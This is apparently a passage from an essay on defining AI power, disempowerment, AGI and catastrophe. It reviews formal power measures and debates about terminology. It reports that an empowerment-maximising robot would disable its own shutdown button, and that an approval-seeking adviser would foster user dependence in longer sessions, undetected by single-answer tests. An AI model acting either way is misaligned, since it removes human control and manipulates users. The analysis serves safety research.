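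The result depends on which goals are averaged. If the rewards always favoured the car park, a woman locked in there would have the greatest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that some choices of goals give the most POWER even to an agent that has been shut down. So they compare situations by swapping the rewards between them in every possible way and counting how often each has more POWER. They prove that if one situation offers all the options of another and more, it has at least as much POWER after most of these swaps. Because an agent that has been shut down has only one option left, they conclude that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

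Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most swaps favour entering it. One could accept that most agents would choose to count sheep for ever, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or one could reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, but then the number of states, which the original argument relied on, is no longer very informative. The fifty parking spaces cause the same problem, since they raise the woman's POWER from 4/5 to 53/54.

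Thorstad adds that POWER differs from what people fear. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be, for example, to save the whales. We can't conclude anything about what would happen to humanity without knowing the agent's goals and what it would do to achieve them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids averages by comparing positions by the sets of prospects an agent can bring about. One position gives more power than another, whatever the agent's goals, if its set contains everything in the other's and more. By this standard the woman has clearly lost power. But often neither set contains the other, so the standard can't rank the two positions. Tarsney also proved that no complete ranking can predict what agents will choose without further assumptions about their goals.

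A four-outcome version of Tarsney's example shows why. In position A, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
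| Hard to please: one outcome is good, three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent does better in A and the hard-to-please one in B, so which position has more POWER depends on how many agents of each kind go into the average. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has the same kind of difficulty with its choice of reference machine. POWER is exact once somebody has chosen the goals, and it has been fruitful in producing theorems, but critics can reasonably ask how much of each result comes from that choice.

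### How many goals can a person attain?

POWER assumes the agent always acts perfectly, but people don't. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed a measure for real people, who have habits, limited attention, and mistaken beliefs about what others will do. They wanted to give AI systems a new objective of increasing human power without guessing what any particular person wants.

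For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. The person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, added up over all the possible goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If each of the four places is a goal, the woman goes from 2 bits to 1, as with empowerment. This measure differs from empowerment when outcomes are uncertain. A choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

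The measure also accounts for mistakes. An AI system that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, while one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably a person picks the option they want. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options. A person with 19 options would pick the one they wanted only 53% of the time. With 5 options, they would do so 83% of the time, but their measured power would fall from 2.4 bits to 1.8. Many people would prefer the 5 options, so a higher ζ might be closer to what they mean by power.

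Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives the formula from explicit requirements. For example, renaming the goals or adding an unattainable one must not change the measured power, and power over two unrelated matters must equal the sum of the power over each. Like Carnap's axioms for inductive probability, these requirements do not determine one number, ζ.

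Because this measure has to ignore names, it can't distinguish the woman's home from the car park either. Whoever draws up the list of goals has to do that, for example by leaving out the fifty parking spaces. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people's goals.

Some evidence suggests that the measure is useful as an objective. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot that knew nothing about a person's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. But Heitzig and Potham expect that such a robot would in most cases disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. By their measure this preserves human power, though many people would call a machine that nobody can destroy a clear case of disempowerment.

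### What can a person guarantee?

A machine can also reduce someone's power by giving advice, without removing any of their options. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) models a person who is always free to ignore an AI adviser but gradually stops doing so. For example, someone starts asking for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

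Before defining power, Oberman set four conditions for an admissible measure:

1. *Prior-free.* It doesn't depend on a choice of how likely different goals are.
2. *Steering, not luck.* It reflects the ability to make outcomes different, rather than how good the outcomes already happen to be.
3. *Calibrated.* The adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect. If the person always obeys, it equals the power of a machine that acts directly.
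4. *Loss-compatible.* One can subtract one value from another to get a number for what the person has lost.

These criteria are in Carnap's manner, adapted to one purpose. The first answers the objection to POWER. The second and third require similarity to ordinary use, the third by fixing two clear cases that any measure must get right. The fourth is needed because the definition is meant to measure a loss. Oberman concludes that POWER fails the first two criteria, and that empowerment fails the fourth because a loss in bits doesn't show what someone can still attain by their own standards.

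Oberman needed two definitions to meet all four conditions. The adviser's power is how far it can move events from the course they would take without it. The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = the best result over all the person's plans, if the adviser sends the worst possible messages

Here x is the person's situation and ε is their reliance, the fraction of the time they do what the adviser recommends. The person has one such value for each goal they might have, and these values together make up their power. The worst messages are considered even if the adviser would never send them. This comes from Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, in which power over someone counts against their freedom even if it is never used.

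Oberman proved that relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. The result holds for every goal, so it doesn't require averaging over goals.

Reliance grows when the adviser encourages it and fades when the person stops using the advice:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

The growth rate is η and the rate of decay is δ. The factor (1 − ε) makes growth slow down as less independence remains to be lost. Starting from 0 with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first three rounds give

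- 0.95 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.185
- 0.95 × 0.185 + 0.1 × 0.815 = 0.257

If the adviser keeps encouraging reliance at this rate, the person's reliance approaches η/(η + δ) = 0.667. Suppose the person scores 1 in a round by following their own plan and 0 by following the worst advice. The score they can guarantee then falls from 1 at the start to 0.743 after three rounds and about 0.333 in the long run.

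### The disempowerment index

Oberman's disempowerment index compares what the person could have attained without the adviser, at the start, with what they can attain now. It has three parts:

index = displacement + channel loss − benevolence credit

Suppose someone could have attained 100 alone. Past advice has led them into a situation where they could attain only 80 alone, so the displacement is 20. They now rely on the adviser so much that they can guarantee only 50, so the channel loss is 30. The adviser's actual advice is better than the worst it could give and lets them attain 70, so the credit is 20. The index is 20 + 30 − 20 = 30.

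Because of the credit, the index follows Pettit less closely than the definition of power it is based on does. If an adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway, the index is 0, however much the person has come to rely on the adviser. Oberman points out that such a person couldn't resist if the kindness stopped. The channel loss by itself is therefore a better measure for anyone worried about domination.

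The index also uses only the goals the person had at the start. If the woman in the earlier example only ever wanted to go home, closing the other three places would cause no loss by this measure. Her guarantee would still fall for other goals she might have had, so the full definition of power would include the loss. Reducing that definition to one number makes the result depend partly on luck again, which the second condition was meant to prevent.

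### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

The definitions have already led to a specific prediction, at least for an idealised adviser whose only reward is the user's approval. In each round, the adviser can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that encourages reliance. The second kind earns less approval now, but users who rely on the adviser more rate it higher later.

In Oberman's example, an adviser that encourages reliance loses 0.1 of approval in that round and raises reliance by up to 0.01, which adds the same amount of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't decay during a session, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. Encouraging reliance in the first round therefore gains about 0.097 of later approval in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session. So the adviser's best policy is never to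 encourage reliance in 15-round sessions, but to do so in 16-round ones.

The figure of 16 rounds depends on the numbers chosen for this example. If each attempt raised reliance by 0.02, the switch would come at 7 rounds. More generally, the same system, with the same rewards, can be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in long ones. A safety test that examines only single answers would not detect this.

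Oberman also used the definitions to compare safeguards. Checking at launch that the user doesn't yet rely on the adviser gives no lasting protection, because the conversations change how much the user relies on it. A fixed limit on reliance bounds the channel loss, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage reliance. Neither reverses displacement that has already happened. These are mathematical results about a simple model, and nobody has yet shown that real reliance follows the equation. The model also assumes that people either obey advice or fall back on a plan that ignores it. It leaves out, for example, a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route.

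### Which concept does each measure capture?

| Measure | What it captures | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | influence over one's surroundings, wanted or not | low, as goals don't count | high once someone fixes the situations and the time span | fairly high for artificial agents, low for people | high |
| Turner and colleagues: POWER | how well a perfect agent could do at many goals | medium | high once someone chooses the goals | high for theorems, disputed for predictions | medium |
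| Heitzig and Potham: human power | a person's real chances of getting what they might want, close to the opposite of Bales's incapacitation | fairly high | high once someone supplies the goals and a model of behaviour | promising in small simulations | low |
| Oberman: guaranteed value | what one person can secure despite an adviser, close to the opposite of domination | high for dependence on advice, low for other losses | high within the model | high for comparing safeguards, untested on real users | medium |

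All four describe a single agent, so none captures humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation is heading, which is what many people, including Kulveit and colleagues, mean by disempowerment.

### From one person to humanity

The obvious next step is to calculate everyone's power and add it up. Heitzig and Potham do this with a formula that gives the least powerful people the most weight:

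total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), added up over all people

The formula is meant to give a higher total when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, and the same total when an all-powerful person is added. The number ξ sets how strongly the formula protects a person's last choice. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. If one of them falls to 0 bits, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. But if there are two others, each with 1 bit, they can make up for it by both rising above 2 bits. Protecting one person's last choice against gains by 8 billion others would require a ξ of about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people in the world.

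The sum also needs a fixed list of people. If it covered only those still alive, killing the least powerful person would raise the total, and an empty world would have an infinite score. Heitzig and Potham's model keeps the list fixed, and they mention that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are problems for larger applications.

Adding up individuals' power can also overstate what they can do together. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. If ten friends choose among four toppings, they have 2 bits each and 20 bits in total, but together they still choose only one pizza with four possible toppings.

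The opposite mistake, counting a loss of power as a gain, is more serious for a definition of disempowerment. In a close election with millions of voters, each of two candidates wins with a probability of about 1/2 whatever one voter does. Under Heitzig and Potham's 2025 formula with ζ = 2, a voter's power over the result is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. Suppose a machine then cancels the election and installs one of the candidates. That outcome is now certain and the other impossible, so the voter's power rises to log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. Every voter's measured power has risen, although the voters together have lost all their power over the result. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also define a group's power by the goals its members can attain together. This would help, but somebody would have to decide which groups to include and how well their members can coordinate.

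Other problems exist for one person and get worse for a whole society. One is that people's goals can change. Oberman's model leaves this out and measures every loss by the goals a person had at the start. Suppose a generation that wanted to govern itself is followed by one that only wants to be entertained, and machines provide the entertainment. This is a great loss by the first generation's goals but no loss by the second's. Always using the older goals doesn't solve the problem, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A measure based on what Europeans wanted in 1600 would count religious toleration as a loss for many of them.

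Skills also fade, but Oberman's index keeps comparing the person with someone who can manage alone as well as they could at the start. Wiping the adviser's memory doesn't restore a driver's lost sense of direction. One driver can relearn it from other people, but if every surgeon in a country has relied on machines for thirty years, there may be nobody left to teach the next ones.

Finally, every measure of loss needs a baseline. For one user, the meaning of "without the adviser" is fairly clear, at least at the start, because we can observe what they do before using it. For humanity, there are several possible baselines. Suppose we could score what people are able to secure for themselves, and the score in 2060 is 50. Humanity has lost 10 if the baseline is a score of 60 before advanced AI, lost 25 if it is a score of 75 in a world that never built advanced AI, and gained 30 if it is a score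 of 20 with all AI switched off in 2060. The last baseline makes people look empowered because they can no longer manage without AI, so it is a poor choice for anyone worried about dependence, though it is the right one for deciding whether to switch AI off.

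## Should these words be kept, split or dropped, and who decides?

AGI, catastrophe and disempowerment each now have several exact definitions, and a definition that suits a contract or a theorem may be useless in a forecast. People could keep the old words and tolerate the vagueness, drop the words, or use a separate term for each purpose. But some of the disagreement may be about values, which no new definition will resolve.

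### Keeping "AGI" vague

In June 2026 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region that is a clear destination from far away but looks blurred on arrival. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* uses a similar analogy, a holiday in New York. The travellers all agree on the general direction while the trip is far off. As it gets closer, they discover that some meant the state and others the city, or that they want to see different Broadway shows.

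The comparison is a reply to people who conclude from today's disagreement that AGI was never a coherent idea. A word can usefully describe a direction of progress even if nobody has settled the point at which it starts to apply. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* goes further and treats the disagreement as a sign that AGI is very close. That inference is weaker, because the disagreement suggests that machines have met some definitions, but not that they will soon meet the others.

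Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, uses a similar image, a fuzzy cloud, to argue for giving the word up. AI's abilities are jagged, so machines could meet one definition of AGI long before another. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, machines might have met all the definitions at about the same time. "New York" works as a destination because the places in it are close together, but the dates at which AI meets each definition may be far apart. The dates people give support Toner's argument. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, while the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey was 2050.

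Vagueness does little harm when someone only wants to say that machines are becoming more general. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, is happy for people to call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI, though it clearly fails a stricter definition under which employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Vagueness does harm when people make plans together. In Toner's example, one person uses "AGI" to mean a model that already exists, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third means a machine that works exactly like a brain. All three could sign a statement about preparing for AGI without agreeing on any action.

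### Dropping it

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- *Illusion of consensus.* A shared word hides disagreement about goals.
- *Bad science.* Nobody can refute a claim about something undefined, and researchers can fit almost any result to it afterwards.
- *Presumed neutrality.* Choices about values look like technical ones.
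- *Goal lottery.* Money, prestige or luck determines which goals researchers adopt, such as top benchmark scores.
- *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- *Exclusion.* Experts in other fields, and the people AI affects, have little say.

They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead, and more people to help choose them. They consider the reply that a better definition would be enough, and credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps. But they think the word has acquired a cultural significance that careful definitions can't remove, and that much of its appeal comes from the promise of one goal for the whole field.

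A good definition would help with the first two traps. The others might well remain even if the field dropped the word, since companies would still compete for top scores. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is at least as contested as AGI. They point out that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods work for a hearing aid, but not so well for a choice between faster medical research and keeping people's jobs.

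*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of those trying to build it, and that promises of AGI help to justify public spending on AI and limits on regulating it. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, has said that nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender's argument is a good reason to distrust such promises, and OpenAI and Microsoft's $100 billion threshold fits it well. Their argument is a weaker reason to drop the word, because sellers benefit most while the word is vague and buyers can't check their claims. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, which is hard to reconcile with what GPT-6 Astra can do in mathematics.

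Some executives have doubts about the term too. In August 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human level AI is not a super useful term* (2025). He said that companies define it differently, and that defining it by work is a problem because work keeps changing. Thirteen months later OpenAI welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Jensen Huang, who agreed that AGI had arrived, has also said that it doesn't really matter, as TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* reports. A company can benefit from both using the term and doubting it, because the term attracts attention and expressing doubt lets the company avoid defining it.

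AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* objects more radically that even an agreed definition wouldn't help. It argues that reaching AGI would not suddenly change AI's effects on the world, so a company's announcement of it gives businesses and governments nothing to act on. That conclusion was too strong in 2025, when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology could still depend on whether AGI had been reached.

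Laws, contracts and forecasts do need some term, which is the usual reply to all these critics, but that term need not be "AGI". California's law defines which developers it covers by a count of computing operations. Even OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used compute thresholds for one purpose. Under the October 2025 terms, they would apply to the models if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. The 2026 amendment then set a fixed end date for the revenue payments (Willison 2026).

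Dates and computing operations are easy to check, but they don't measure what a system can do. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing, the model could stay below California's threshold. A legislature that wants to base a law on ability still has to define that ability.

### Splitting it

Toner would replace the term AGI with more specific milestones, depending on what the speaker expects to happen. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up sharply could talk about fully automated AI research, and someone worried about a takeover could talk about AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a discussion of Toner's essay, adds that specific terms make it easier to show a theory is false, though people don't always welcome this.

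The same approach works for all three words. Some of the labels below already exist, and others are only suggestions.

| Old word | Purpose | Narrower term | Conclusion that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | to warn of faster AI progress | fully automated AI research | "Most jobs will go." |
| AGI | to plan for job losses | AI as adaptable as a person, at no more than a person's pay | "AI will soon improve itself." |
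| Catastrophe | to decide which risks companies must disclose | reportable mass harm | "Civilisation is in danger." |
| Catastrophe | to compare forecasts of worldwide disaster | death of a tenth of humanity within five years | "Humanity will never recover." |
| Disempowerment | to study chatbot users | situational disempowerment | "Voters are losing their influence." |
| Disempowerment | to study humanity's future | disenfranchisement, in Bales's sense | "People will go hungry." |

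The main drawback of splitting a term is that people can no longer pool their forecasts and evidence. Suppose 400 experts will each answer one question. If the organisers divide the experts among four narrower questions, each question gets 100 answers, and the random error in each average roughly doubles. But if all 400 answered a question about "AGI" and understood the term in four different ways, their average would only seem more precise.

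Forecasts that use different definitions can still be compared when meeting one definition implies meeting the other. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can also do more than 90% of tasks better than the median worker. So a forecaster who gives the first a 30% chance by 2040 must give the second at least 30% by then. Averaging the two forecasts would still be a mistake, but each limits the other.

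Choosing the narrower terms isn't easy either. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists more than half a dozen candidates and finds fault with several. One is the arrival of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but that would come after the events most worth preparing for. Another is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to do much about it. They could lose that ability gradually, so the point may have no particular date.

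A new word may also become as vague as the old one. Toner recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still distant enough that a word giving only a rough direction is useful. An objection raised in the discussion of Toner's essay is that superintelligence may not be distant in every field, and Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* suggests that companies have already started to blur the word's meaning.

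### When the dispute is about values

Some disputes continue after everyone has explained what they mean. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that this is unavoidable for certain concepts, such as art and democracy. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call their own team "the champions" and can give good reasons for this, because all the teams developed their styles from the play of one team they admire.

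Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept. The last two distinguish it from a confusion in which people use one word for different things and could stop arguing once they noticed.

| Condition | AGI | Catastrophe | Disempowerment of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The word credits someone with a valued achievement | mostly | no | no, but its opposite, self-government, does |
| 2. The achievement has several parts | yes | yes, if harm counts | yes |
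| 3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. What counts may change in ways nobody can predict | yes | to some extent | yes |
| 5. Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends it | yes | seldom | yes |
| 6. All sides accept the authority of an original example | doubtful | no | arguably, the democratic tradition |
| 7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to develop what that example achieved | partly | no | arguably |

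AGI meets most of the conditions. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Anyone who chooses between tests for AGI has to decide which abilities are worth more. Morris and colleagues, for example, leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI, while Steve Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in an ordinary American home.

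The sixth condition is the difficult one, and Aguilera Briones left it undecided for intelligence. The obvious original example is the human mind. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that people used the term AGI to try to return to the field's original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made everyone else's research look narrow. Ben Goertzel, an AGI pioneer, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Evnine (2014) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* that this condition is the key to Gallie's theory, so it can't simply be ignored. If AGI doesn't meet it, much of the dispute may be ordinary confusion, which separate terms could clear up.

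"Catastrophe" fits Gallie's account poorly. California's legislators lowered their threshold from 100 victims to 50 without having to claim they had discovered what the word really means. "Existential catastrophe" is more contested, because it depends on which futures would be good.

Disempowerment is the best candidate of the three, because its opposite is close to democracy, Gallie's own example. Gallie pointed out that democracy can mean mainly that a majority can remove its government, that every citizen has an equal chance to hold office, or that citizens continuously take part in politics. Suppose AI systems make all of a country's decisions, and citizens can only vote every four years on whether to replace them. These people still have power by the first standard but have lost nearly all of it by the third.

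Giving each kind of loss its own name would make this argument clearer, but people would still disagree about which loss a government must prevent. Gallie similarly noticed that showing people how a word serves different functions for different groups doesn't end the dispute, because each group insists that its own function is the important one.

Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would value their opponents' criticism and argue better. He also considered a less hopeful possibility, that they would give up on persuasion and turn to force. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) suggests that designers who work with such concepts could copy the ways society already deals with them. For disempowerment, that would presumably mean elections, courts and public debate, where measurements would be used as evidence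 but would not settle the question.

"AGI" is worth keeping as a loose name for a direction in AI development, but people should use a narrower term whenever money, law or a forecast depends on the definition. "Catastrophe" can safely have several thresholds if each has its own label. "Disempowerment" needs separate terms for individuals and for humanity, and even then people will have to settle part of its meaning politically.

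### A worked case: AI safety

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a *concept*, a general idea that people can widely accept, from a *conception*, a particular interpretation of it. People who agree that justice matters may have different conceptions of justice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three conceptions of AI safety as a field of research:

- The *Safety Conception* covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
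- The *Catastrophic Conception* covers only or mainly research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The *Engineering Conception* covers only research that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

They borrow Sally Haslanger's distinction between the manifest concept, which people think they are using, and the operative concept, which guides how they apply the word. Many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but in practice they often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

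Harding and Kirk-Giannini then say that the concept should explain what the field's central research has in common and help to reduce harm from AI. They argue that the Safety Conception serves both purposes best. Work on interpreting models, for instance, has no special connection to catastrophes, and the contents of a language model's training data explain both why it produces hate speech and why it gives instructions for making bombs. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power.

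Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about the first purpose is fairly convincing. Their argument about the second is harder to assess, because they compare imagined research communities and stipulate that the one with the Safety Conception ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A community that did this well would prevent more harm than one that ignored some of the options, but adopting a broad definition doesn't make anyone good at ranking. Funders might prefer problems they can already measure, and neglect work on unlikely disasters that a narrower field would have protected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it doesn't deserve priority over other work.

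Both conceptions can be abused. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that under the narrow one, companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. *Alignment and Safety Part One* says that the Trump administration and technology companies have used the broad one's association with racial and gender bias to dismiss worries about unemployment, disempowerment and extinction. Official usage has sometimes been broad too. Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination under safety.

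The choice helps determine whose research gets funding and whom ministers consult. Under the Catastrophic Conception, whoever sets the threshold for catastrophe also partly decides who counts as a safety expert.

### Who can make a definition stick?

A legislature can make a definition binding, but only for its own laws, unless other legislatures copy it, as New York copied California. Judges must then apply that definition even if it differs from ordinary usage. A forecasting platform can likewise define the terms in its own questions, but it can't fairly change the wording after people have made their forecasts, even when the tests a question names are no longer in use.

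Standards bodies depend more on persuasion. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering organisation, and hoped to provide a common language. A standard can make comparisons easier, but setting one still involves choices about values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that if only large companies promote their visions of AGI, those companies' values will win through power, without legitimacy. A standards body would be an improvement only if people outside those companies had a say in it.

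None of these bodies controls ordinary usage. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* points out that many people will keep their earlier understanding of a term even after scientists redefine it. If researchers announced a breakthrough because a robot had recognised itself in a mirror, readers would think of sentience. Chalmers has failed to change usage even in small academic communities, which suggests the same.

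Ordinary usage isn't a neutral authority either. jasmi.news' *AGI (disambiguation)* traces the way people talk about AI, including its timelines and risk scenarios, to about 50 people in a subculture mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. The number is surely rhetorical, but if a small group chose the vocabulary, following current usage partly means agreeing with that group.

Companies decide what to call their own products and often write the thresholds for their own safety rules. They are well placed to do this because they know their systems best and can revise a policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a developer saves money when fewer models need safeguards, so it has a reason to set a threshold high, or to raise it after seeing a model's test results. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was one remedy for a similar conflict. Aguilera Briones's audit would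 at least record who stands to gain. It would also help if companies settled their definitions before testing a model, and published the verdict under the old definition whenever they adopted a new one.

The same precautions apply to campaigners and safety researchers, because public alarm can bring them funding and influence. They could call 51 serious injuries a catastrophe and let readers imagine millions of deaths, or quote a survey about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as if it were about extinction alone.
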